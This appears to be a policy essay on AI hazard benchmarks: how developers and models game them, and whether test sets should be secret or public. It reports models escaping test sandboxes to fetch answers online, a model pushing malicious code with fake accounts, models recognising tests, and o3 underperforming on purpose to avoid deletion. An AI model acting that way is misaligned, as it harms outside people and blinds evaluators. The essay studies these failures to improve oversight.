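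*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) warns of similar gaps in official draft guidelines for automated benchmarks from CAISI, the American testing centre. If the guidelines rely on access to the model through a programming interface and focus narrowly on accuracy, assessors will not measure how the finished product behaves when it can search the web, or whether its safety mechanisms work.

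A common list of threats is still useful as a minimum, because it stops a developer from ignoring biological weapons, for example. But assessors may miss other threats if they treat the list as complete, and scoring software can encourage them to do so. If a tool can only score capture-the-flag tasks, assessors who rely on it are unlikely to test whether the model could trick an employee into handing over a password.

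This suggests sharing scoring software fairly freely while making sure that some assessors work from different threat models. Littlewood and colleagues report that if five versions of a program are to be built using three equally good methods, it is better to split the versions two, two and one among the methods than three, one and one. A regulator could divide five testers among three threat models in the same way. But the result assumes that one success is enough, so it applies only if the regulator acts on any single tester's alarm. If the regulator waited for a majority of testers to agree, using different methods could make it more likely to miss a danger.

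## What happens when developers and models optimize for a known test

Even when testers work from different threat models, their tests can lose value once developers know what is in them. A developer whose release date depends on a score has a reason to change that score, and some ways of doing so don't make the model any less dangerous.

This is an instance of Goodhart's law. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy collapsed once policymakers used them for control. Marilyn Strathern later stated the idea more generally, saying that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it.

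Gao and colleagues demonstrated the effect in an experiment on reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer and which developers use to train chatbots. According to the summary in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), the predicted rating kept rising as training went on, but past a certain point the answers got worse. The charts that developers usually watch during training did not show the decline, which appeared only on a separate measure that the training had not targeted.

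*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy to AI evaluation. The taxonomy covers four ways a measure can fail, all of which can affect a hazard test. In regressional failure, a developer that picks the lowest-scoring of many versions of a model partly picks the luckiest one. In extremal failure, a score that tracks ability in ordinary models may not track it in an unusual one, such as a model trained on data from which certain material was deliberately removed. In causal failure, a developer may change something that accompanies the ability, such as the model's use of technical jargon, rather than the ability itself. In adversarial failure, anyone who wants a particular result can exploit the test's weaknesses.

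### Why hazard tests reverse the usual incentive

Developers want high scores on ordinary benchmarks because customers read them as a sign of quality, but they usually want low scores on hazard tests. Most evidence of gamed benchmarks concerns inflated scores. It shows that developers respond to tests, but not how often hazard scores are too low.

Car emissions tests are a closer parallel because, as in dangerous capability assessment, a low result is the good one. Gal (2024), in *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, recalls that American regulators caught Volkswagen in 2015 selling cars that switched to a cleaner mode during laboratory tests. On the road, their nitrogen oxide emissions were 40 times the legal limit. Gal, who advised the British taskforce that became AISI, concludes that evaluators should always assume someone is trying to break their test.

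Developers probably have less incentive for their models to score low on hacking than on biological weapons, because defenders want models that are good at hacking. OpenAI, for example, invites security teams to apply for access to its cyber-capable models, and a high score may help attract them.

| What changes the score | Usual effect on a hazard score | Effect on the hazard itself |
|---|---|---|
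| The model saw the answers in training | Rises | Little or none |
| The developer trained it on similar tasks | Rises | Usually rises too, perhaps by less |
| The developer removed the knowledge tested | Falls | Falls if attackers need that knowledge and can't restore it |
| The developer trained it to withhold answers | Falls | Falls for as long as attackers can't get round the training |
| The model recognizes the test and holds back | Falls | None |

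### Answers in the training data and on the internet

Contamination can happen unintentionally, because benchmarks and their solutions circulate online and developers train on internet text. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, includes a unique marker string so that developers can filter its text out of their training data. GPT-4 had memorised the marker, according to *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026), and OpenAI left BIG-bench out of the model's published results.

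On a hazard test, contamination mostly causes false alarms, since a model may reproduce a known exploit without being able to find a new one. But it can also hide a danger when assessors compare a new model with an older one. Suppose the older model could solve 40 percent of the tasks on its own but scored 55 percent because it had seen some of the answers. A new model that hasn't seen them and solves 50 percent would look less capable, so an assessor might clear it.

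Researchers can check for contamination by writing new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty. Scale AI did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of new problems modeled on a popular school arithmetic test. Some models did noticeably worse on the new questions, while the leading models of the time showed little drop.

If a model scores lower on a rewritten version of a hazard test, the original was probably contaminated. If it scores higher, the developer may have removed or suppressed exactly what the original covered, in which case the original score understated the danger. Either conclusion requires evidence that the two versions are equally hard, which is difficult to get when the test is a simulated network that takes months to build.

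Models with tools can also look for the answers during the test. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI was running models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. Fortune (2026) reports that the benchmark was freely available, and Willison (2026) dates the paper describing it to 11 May. OpenAI had given the models no direct internet access, but they escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and obtained them from its systems. OpenAI (2026) concludes that the models were intensely focused on the narrow goal of solving the test.

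OpenAI had no interest in an inflated hazard score, so in this case the optimizing came from the models, which were trying to complete their assigned task. A developer's incentives and a model's can therefore push the same score in opposite directions. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports another case, in which Kimi K3 left a test environment to find a benchmark's answers online.

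### Training on similar tasks

A developer can fit a model to a test without using any leaked questions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes "adaptive overfitting", in which developers repeatedly test a model on a benchmark and adjust its training, so information about the benchmark influences their decisions.

Some of the change in the score may be luck, as when a developer tests several versions of a model and reports the lowest score. Suppose 20 versions each have a true success rate of 40 percent on a 100-task hazard test. If their errors are independent, the lowest score will average about 31 percent. The developer could release that version sincerely believing that its safety training had worked.

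Training can also raise both a model's score and the danger it poses. Moonshot, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, found that the models' ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily with further training. It traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning, according to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot had not set out to teach the models this skill, but the higher score still reflected a more dangerous model.

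### Removing the knowledge tested

If extra security data makes a model more dangerous, removing it should make the model less dangerous. How much less depends on whether the developer removes what attackers need or only what the test covers.

Suppose there are ten ways to carry out an attack, and the model gives an attacker an independent 20 percent chance of success with each. An attacker who tries all ten has an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If a test covers three of the ten and the developer removes all of the model's knowledge about those three, the model's score falls to zero, but the attacker's chance falls only to 79 percent.

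Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, is a harder case because the company removed security-related data broadly instead of targeting a few known test topics. It took this data out of both a late stage of general training and the reinforcement learning, but kept general coding tasks. It then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to build an exploit that would let it run any code it chose.

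Constantin reports that a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent of the tasks, while the released version solved 81 percent. So the cuts had a measurable effect, but the released model is still far better at this kind of hacking than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3 percent.

In its defence, Moonshot says the model does not advance what attackers can already do. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes its aim of not releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". DeepSeek's rival open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same test, so the cuts moved K3.1 Pro from above it to below it. An attacker choosing between the two as released would have less reason to pick Moonshot's. But if a regulator had set a limit of 85 percent on this test, the cuts would have turned a clear failure into a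 pass, and it isn't obvious that a 9.5-point drop should be enough to change the result.

The score alone doesn't show how much harder an attacker's work became. If every task were equally hard and attempts were independent, the cuts would have lowered the success rate per attempt from about 54 percent to 43 percent. Five attempts with the released model would then succeed 94 percent of the time, more often than three with the unfiltered one. Real tasks differ in difficulty, though, and some may now be beyond the released model however often it tries. Further tests could distinguish these possibilities:

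| Further test | Result if the danger fell | Result if mainly the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts and larger token budgets | The gap between the two versions stays | The gap closes |
| Other hacking tasks, such as attacks on whole networks | The filtered version does worse there too | The two versions do equally well |
| Security manuals supplied during the task | The filtered version still does worse | It catches up |
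| Fine-tuning on security material | Recovery takes a lot of data and expertise | Recovery is quick and cheap |
| Trials with people posing as attackers | They achieve less with the filtered version | They achieve as much |

For K3.1 Pro, the fine-tuning test is probably the most important. Moonshot promised to publish the weights by 4 November, and anyone who has them can try to restore what the company removed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filtering probably didn't remove any security knowledge from K3's earliest training. Giving the model manuals would be even easier, since it can process a million tokens at once.

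Outsiders can do only part of this work. The British and American institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, as The Decoder describes. It scored 32.2 percent, while leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Repeating the test on K3.1 Pro would give a useful score on tasks that Moonshot didn't choose. But to measure what the cuts achieved, testers would also need the unfiltered version, which only Moonshot has. A standard could require developers who credit a low score to filtering to give testers both versions.

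### Suppressing answers without removing the capability

A developer can also leave the knowledge in place and train the model to withhold it. Gal illustrates this with an imaginary model that gives cooking instructions. When asked how to take chips out of hot oil and a cake out of the oven, the model answers both questions safely, so its measured risk is zero. If the user adds that the kitchen has no utensils, the model recommends using fingers for the chips, and the measured risk rises to one half. If there are no gloves either, both answers become dangerous. Only the prompts changed between these tests, and somebody could always find a worse one, so Gal treats the measured risk as a lower bound on the true risk.

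This is why assessors switch safeguards off to measure capability. OpenAI did so in its July test, and AISI does so in many of its own. In the joint test of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not block the hacking tasks, so there was little to switch off.

Suppression can still reduce the real hazard considerably if a company keeps its model on its own servers, monitors use and blocks users who attack the safeguards. If the weights are public, an attacker can retrain the model in private for as long as necessary. An assessor could therefore report two scores for a hosted model, one with safeguards on and one with them off. For an open model, the more relevant score is the one measured after a serious attempt to remove the safeguards.

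Training can also change what a model states without changing what it does, as an AISI investigation shows. In a cyber evaluation in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against real people outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

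Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the episode in simulation and inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's notes that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. With about four of them, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With all 16, it still attacked in every run they observed. They suggest that its safety training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, Mythos 5 would have scored reassuringly well on a standard questionnaire about the ethics of hacking, and a developer could have trained it to score even higher without preventing the attack.

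### Models that recognize a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) defines it to also include the model changing its behaviour in response, and argues that it increasingly undermines tests that only observe a model's behaviour from outside.

A model can internally distinguish tests from real use without mentioning it. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. The classifiers could separate test prompts from real ones, and they correctly labelled existing safety evaluations as tests. This suggests that the model already represents those evaluations as artificial. It does not show that the model uses this information, and the model could still behave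 identically in both settings.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges and measured how often 2026 models attacked someone outside the challenge. This measures what a model chooses to do rather than what it can do, but recognizing a test could distort either measurement. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60 percent of runs. The rates for newer Claude models were 1 percent for Opus 5, 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

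The newer models also reasoned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, so AISI could not confidently credit the lower attack rates to better alignment. Mythos 5 considered whether it was being tested in only 2 percent of runs, but it identified the purpose in 45 percent of cases when asked afterwards. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness explains the change, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

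Suppose a model attacks in 10 percent of the runs it classifies as real and in none of those it classifies as likely tests. If it classifies nine in ten assessment runs as likely tests, the assessor will see attacks in 1 percent of runs, a tenth of the rate in runs the model classifies as real.

Awareness can also push results the other way. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89 percent of runs, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent. A model that recognizes a simulation may attack more readily there than it would in a real environment. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise assessors to treat such attacks as important evidence of a problem, because Mythos 5 mistook real targets for simulated ones. Their evidence comes mainly from the models' written reasoning, which may not fully show what drives the models' behaviour.

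Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, is the most direct threat to a capability test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score, although nobody had instructed it to preserve itself. The experiment shows that a model can underperform on purpose, but it provides little evidence of how often models do so in ordinary assessments, because the note made the stakes unusually explicit.

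In that case the model's reasoning showed that it was underperforming deliberately. An assessor who saw only the answers would have recorded a low score in chemistry. Reading the reasoning helps as long as it reflects what the model is doing. Fine-tuning on a few correct answers may also help, because a model that already has the skill should recover it faster than one that has to learn it. In December 2025 AISI published an exercise that tested ten methods of detecting deliberate underperformance.

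### When optimizing for a test is good

Supporters of common tests can fairly answer much of this criticism by pointing out that if a test matches the hazard, a developer that optimizes for it makes its model safer, much as practising for a driving test makes a learner a better driver. Regulators want developers to respond to the test, because it would be pointless if nobody did.

Optimizing for a known test makes a model safer only if the easiest way to lower the score is to make the model less dangerous. The tasks have to cover the routes an attacker could take and change often enough that the developer can't prepare for particular ones. The tester needs the resources an attacker would have, including larger budgets and, for an open model, the ability to fine-tune it. The model also has to behave in the test as it would in use. A fixed virology quiz fails most of these conditions. A test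 in which the model attacks a series of unfamiliar networks, with safeguards off and a large budget, comes closer to meeting them, because the main way to lower that score would be to make the model worse at attacking networks.

CSIS recommends measuring how much closer a model brings a particular actor to a specified harm, and which human interventions and physical constraints remain. Developers would find this measure harder to game than a count of correct answers, because they would have to change what the attacker achieves. They would also get credit for useful steps that a knowledge test does not capture, such as restricting access to a model that helps with one critical stage of an attack.

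Even an imperfect test can do some good. In the example with ten methods of attack, the developer's narrow response cut the attacker's chance of success from 89 percent to 79 percent. The test becomes harmful if the regulator treats the score of zero as proof of safety and lets the developer drop other safeguards.

### Why a common test raises the reward

Standardization gives developers more reason to optimize for a test, because one score then affects more decisions. Suppose a failed assessment would delay a release and cost the developer $4 million, and preparing a model to pass a particular test without making it any safer costs $1 million. If five assessors use different tests and any one of them can hold up the release, the developer has to spend $5 million to avoid losing $4 million. If all five use the same test, it has to spend only $1 million.

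Preparation doesn't always work, which widens the difference. If the developer had an 80 percent chance of getting past each test, it would get past all five different tests only about a third of the time ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

A common test can also become less informative without anyone intending to deceive. As more people write about it and post solutions, more of it ends up in training data without any effort by developers, and models could learn to recognize its format. Engineers who expect a regulator to use the test will also run it during development and notice when a change lowers the score.

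The pressure to optimize for a test depends on which parts of the assessment are standardized. If the standard names a single public test, a developer can prepare for that test alone, but if it fixes only the threat model and token budget and lets assessors write their own tasks, the developer still has to prepare for a wide range of attacks. Hiding the tasks until testing begins makes preparation harder, though a model can still recognize a test that looks artificial.

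## Whether standard test sets should be secret or published

Hiding a test's tasks from developers also hides them from anyone else who might find a mistake in them. A regulator that adopts a common test therefore has to decide how much of it to publish, and can decide separately for the method, the tasks, the threshold and the scores. With a held-out test set, for example, the assessor withholds the tasks from developers and models until testing begins but can publish everything else.

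### What each choice gives and costs

Publishing a test set lets outsiders find errors in it. The audits of CyberGym, τ-bench and CVE-Bench were possible because anyone could read the tasks and the scoring code. If a secret test had similar faults, the agency's own staff might notice them, but outsiders couldn't find them or learn whether anyone had checked.

Other testers can also rerun a published test, perhaps with a larger token budget, to see whether the result holds, and developers can find out in advance what the regulator expects. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) argues that a developer should be able to predict, before a training run ends, whether the government will review its model. On a hazard test, knowing the threshold mostly helps a developer plan safeguards and leave time for the review, but knowing the items also helps it train the model to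 do well on the test.

The drawbacks of publication include contamination and the deliberate optimization described in the previous section. Filtering the training data only partly prevents contamination. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) notes that test items also leak as close paraphrases, which a search for the exact wording would miss.

Unlike ordinary benchmark tasks, the tasks in hazard tests can also be dangerous in themselves. The answer key to a question about making a virus spread more easily is a set of instructions for doing so. A hacking task built on an unpatched flaw reveals the flaw to attackers. Records of the model's attempts are risky too. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies redact sensitive passages or restrict who can read the most hazardous reports. But redaction makes a record less useful for finding errors, because the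 hazardous step may be the one whose scoring is in dispute.

Keeping test sets secret avoids most of these problems, but a secret collection of working exploits is worth stealing. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a similar concern about federal systems that gather model details and cyber-threat data in one place. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether two companies used the same test.

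### How a secret test wears out

A secret test loses value even if nobody leaks an item, because the developer can learn about the items from the scores. The previous section described a model that helps with ten methods of attack and a test that covers three of them. If the regulator keeps those three secret but provides a score on request, the developer can remove the model's knowledge of one method, get a score, restore the knowledge and repeat this for the next method. After eleven scores, including one for the unaltered model, it knows which three methods the test covers. It can then remove the model's knowledge of those three, and the model will score zero although it still helps with the other seven. Real scores are noisy, so the developer would need more of them to identify the three methods.

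Statisticians call it adaptive reuse when a developer chooses each new model in light of earlier scores on the same test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that a held-out set gives a valid estimate only while the model is independent of it. Once a developer has adjusted a model in response to a score, the next model depends partly on the test items, including their peculiarities.

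If a developer fixes $k$ models in advance and tests them all on the same $n$ items, the largest error is, up to constants, about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}}$$

If it designs each model after seeing the previous scores, the error can reach about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

With 1,000 items and 100 submissions, the first is about 0.07 and the second about 0.32, where 1 is a perfect score.

The larger error comes from using models' scores to combine their answers. Suppose a developer builds 100 models that answer a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions at random, with each model always giving the same answer to the same question. Nearly all will score within a few points of 50 percent. The developer then builds a new model that answers each question by a majority vote of the 100, reversing the votes of those that scored below 50 percent. The new model will score about 60 percent, although its answers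 still reflect no knowledge of the subject. Picking the best of the 100 would give about 54 percent. The developer never has to see a question, and could instead get a score of about 40 percent by reversing the final vote.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied this problem in machine learning competitions, where entrants submit again and again to climb a leaderboard. Their method, called the Ladder, releases a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the entrant can't learn from small fluctuations. They prove that its error is never worse than about $(\log k/n)^{1/3}$. For 1,000 items, the three formulas give:

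| Scores requested | Models fixed in advance | Models adapted to earlier scores | Adapted, with the Ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

These figures leave out constants, so they show how fast the error can grow, not how large it will be. In the voting trick, the actual error after 100 scores was 0.10. But hazard tests usually have far fewer than 1,000 items. Cybench has 40 tasks, for which the second formula gives 0.5 after ten scores.

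Reusing a test set often does much less damage in practice than the theory allows. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes new test sets for two image-recognition benchmarks that researchers had reused for years. Models scored lower on the new images, but each point of improvement on the old set came with more than a point on the new one. If researchers had mostly been fitting their models to the old images, the gains on the new ones would have been smaller. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers a partial explanation. Models make similar mistakes, so testing many of them reveals less about the test set than testing the same number of unrelated models. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) shows that bias also builds more slowly when questions have more possible answers. With $m$ possible answers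 to each question, it takes on the order of $m$ times as many scores to produce the same bias as with two.

This is only moderately reassuring for hazard tests. Most of the image researchers had no reason to exploit the test set, because they wanted their models to recognize images in general, but a developer whose release depends on a low score does. Counting one company's submissions may also understate how much reuse has weakened the test set, since each published model carries some information about the test set into later models, as *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) points out. A company that builds on a rival's open model could benefit from the rival's scores without requesting any itself.

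An assessor can keep a secret test set useful for longer by allowing fewer submissions. For example, it could give each developer only two scores per model, counting all versions of a model together. Developers would then get less help checking whether their safety training had worked.

Coarse feedback is another defence. If the developer in the example learned only whether its model was above or below a threshold, removing one method at a time would often leave the result unchanged, so the developer would learn nothing. The Ladder would need changing for hazard tests, because the developer's "best" score is the lowest and the method would hide the scores of versions that turned out more dangerous. The regulator would have to see every score, even if the developer did not. The Ladder also does not stop leakage completely. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes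 an attack that exploits the scores the Ladder releases, and proposes replacing each of them with an estimate from a random resample of the items.

Dwork and colleagues' own method, Thresholdout, seems better suited to hazard tests. The developer would run a set of public practice tasks, and the assessor would run the secret ones. If the two scores were close, the developer would receive only a confirmation. If they were far apart, it would receive the score on the secret tasks with random noise added. The assessor could answer very many such queries if the scores didn't disagree too often. A disagreement would also be informative, for the same reason as a gap between a test and its rewritten version.

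New test items are the most complete defence, because no one can use old scores to learn about the specific tasks an assessor writes later. They are also the most expensive, since a single unpublished software flaw can cost up to $100,000.

### The classified American benchmark

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a common, secret cyber test. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified process for benchmarking models' advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials, and the agencies share assessments with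 developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Under a voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether its model is designated as covered. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. The order bars interpreting the framework as a mandatory licence.

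The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Observers had expected the framework to be published, because the order classifies only the benchmarking process. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) then reported that only participating companies would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. It was also unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system.

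There is a good case for classifying the tasks. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order but acknowledges that classification keeps adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that leading developers privately told the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. A public test of that ability would probably have had to show which kinds of encryption were at risk.

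VandeHei also describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the best models, which is a practical reason to put it in charge. But he reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often an officially voluntary benchmark determines whether a model is released.

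The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no qualified outsider to catch errors. This slightly overstates the director's role, since the order has three agencies build the benchmark together. But all three are part of the government, so the objection about errors would hold even if they also judged every model together. Without outside reviewers, a faulty task in a classified benchmark could lower every model's score for years.

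Hickok adds that the order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, the congressional auditor. Outside researchers can't learn how the agencies set the threshold or whether they apply it consistently. The government's civilian testing centre might have filled some of the gap, but Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report that officials told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews. The centre's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI still came out afterwards.

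Secrecy about the threshold and the framework is harder to defend than secrecy about the tasks. According to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, the public won't learn the criteria, the covered companies or the trusted partners, among other things. Knowing how long a review can last or how a company can appeal would be of little use to an adversary but quite useful to a competitor. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that critics of the framework warn the government may be deciding who gets a head start. Companies outside the briefings would also have to choose whether to opt in without having read the terms, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*.

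### Blind data under a public plan

Another part of the government began a much more open programme in the same summer. On 24 July, NIST (2026) published a road map for its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests models on data that their developers have never seen. Outside organisations each supply an original dataset and a task. Developers volunteer models, and NIST runs them in a closed environment. The evaluation plan is public, and so is a leaderboard that lists each model by name with its score, the metric and the uncertainty.

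NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists three initial tasks, which concern quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos. The program does not test for hazards. It started with results from a single model, and NIST plans to expand it to hundreds of tasks. NIST protects the data and models as controlled unclassified information, a level below classified. That protection is probably adequate for video clips but not for unpatched software flaws or laboratory protocols.

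The design could still work for hazard tests, since NIST withholds the items and publishes almost everything else. A developer knows what kind of task to expect and how NIST will score it, and can compare its result with others. But the leaderboard also gives precise feedback, so developers that submit repeatedly could make the test data less reliable, as described above. The usual measures of uncertainty would not reveal this, because they assume that the model is independent of the items.

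NIST also warns against assuming that a model will do as well on new data and tasks as it does on AITE's. A regulator would need to be even more careful about assuming this with a hazard test, where the new tasks are real attacks.

### What bank regulators disclose

American bank regulators have argued for longer about whether to keep their tests secret or publish them. Each year the Federal Reserve estimates how much the largest banks would lose in a severe recession, and uses the result to set part of the capital they must hold. It publishes the recession scenario and each bank's result, but for years it withheld most details of the models it used to calculate those results.

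When the Federal Reserve reviewed this policy in 2017, it gave two reasons for not disclosing everything. Banks could change their business in ways that improved the result without reducing their risks. They might also copy the official models instead of building their own, and then all overlook the same dangers, which it called a "model monoculture". In 2019 the Fed settled on partial disclosure and began publishing estimated loss rates for groups of loans and for hypothetical portfolios. A bank could then see roughly how the models treated a risky mortgage without being able to reconstruct them.

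Banks continued to complain that their results swung from year to year for reasons they could neither predict nor challenge, and their trade associations sued in December 2024. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve largely reversed its position. It published documentation of its models for comment and proposed to publish its models and scenarios for comment before using them. In February 2026 it decided to leave the banks' stress-test capital requirements unchanged until 2027 while it considered the responses.

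| | Classified cyber benchmark | AITE | Bank stress tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Classified | Published | Models published for comment in 2025 |
| Items | Classified | Withheld | Scenario published each year |
| Threshold | Classified | None | Capital rules published |
| Scores | Shared "as appropriate" | Public leaderboard | Published for each bank |

The reversal followed a lawsuit and years of complaints about fairness, so it doesn't show that the earlier worry about gaming was wrong. Banks also have less room to game a published test than AI developers do. To improve its result, a bank normally has to change what it owns or lends, and regulators can inspect both. A developer can train away the knowledge that a published test covers without changing the rest of the model. Publishing example results, as the Federal Reserve did from 2019, is easier to copy. An AI regulator could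 publish the scores of a few older models on its secret test and describe what each could do, so that developers would know roughly what a given score means.

### Designs between secrecy and publication

One option is to publish the threshold that triggers testing but keep the tests secret. De Mooy points to export controls, where the government published thresholds, such as the bit length of an encryption key, but classified its assessment methods. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how the government ran its tests. For AI, the public trigger could be the computing power used in training or a list of capabilities. De Mooy regards computing power as only a screen, because later training can change what a model can do without pushing it over the threshold. The secret tests would then determine whether the model is dangerous. De Mooy would also give developers a written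 explanation of the decision, with narrow redactions, and an appeal to a different authority. A developer that knows why its model failed can sometimes show that the test was wrong. But a developer whose model wrongly passed has no reason to appeal, so appeals would correct false alarms much more often than missed dangers.

**Published retired items.** An assessor can replace part of the test each year and publish the items it removes. If it chooses those items at random, outsiders can use them to estimate how many of the live items are faulty. For example, if they find 5 faulty items among 100 retired ones, the fault rate in the whole set is probably between about 2 and 11 percent. If the assessor chose which items to retire, it could hold back the faulty ones and bias the estimate. This design works better for hacking tests than for biology tests, because a software flaw becomes much less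 dangerous once most users have installed the patch, while instructions for making a pathogen stay dangerous.

**Cleared outside reviewers.** For material that can never be public, the Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, and they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. However, the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds much of the centres' work, so they would be less independent of the agency whose benchmark they reviewed than of the companies. Adding a reviewer who answers to Congress is one way to address this.

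**Secure joint testing.** None of these designs protects both the test and the model when an assessor runs a secret test on a developer's private model. If the assessor sends its prompts to the developer's servers, the developer can read them, and a single run may expose the whole test. If the developer hands over the model instead, it risks losing its most valuable property. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to keep both the test and the model secret.

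The method relies on a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory and produce a signed fingerprint of the software they are running. The developer and the assessor both check the fingerprint, so they know what the enclave will do with their data. The developer then uploads its model and the assessor uploads its prompts, both encrypted. The enclave runs only code that both have approved and releases only the results they agreed on.

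Trask and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model. The prompts, whose subjects included weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark. No model had processed them before. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, encrypted the prompts and judged the model's answers. In a second test, Singapore's AI safety institute used its own private prompts.

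The pilot shows that the method can work on a commercial model, but it did not provide the full protection. The guarantee assumes that the cloud provider and the chip maker won't collude against a user. Here Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the signed fingerprint, so AVERI had to trust the company it was hiding the prompts from. AVERI also knowingly accepted that it could not inspect some of Google's code. Trask and colleagues report that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing does. Larger models would need many enclaves working together, which they have not yet built. Hazard tests are harder still, because a hacking test needs a network for the model to attack, and the assessor would have to fit that network inside the enclave too.

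Cryptography can also show that an assessor did not change the test after seeing the results. Before testing, the assessor combines the items with a random number, runs them through a standard formula and publishes the short code that comes out. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), such a commitment must be hiding, so that the code reveals nothing about the items, and binding, so that nobody can later produce different items that match it. Hiding requires the random number, because without it a developer could guess that a secret threshold was 50 percent, run the guess through the formula and see whether the code matched.

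*TRUCE* (2024) applies cryptographic commitments to private benchmarks. An assessor might show a reviewer one good set of test items and then test a company on another. If the assessor gives both the reviewer and the company the same commitment to the items, it can prove that the two sets are the same. A secure enclave simplifies the proof because it can check the items against the commitment before running them.

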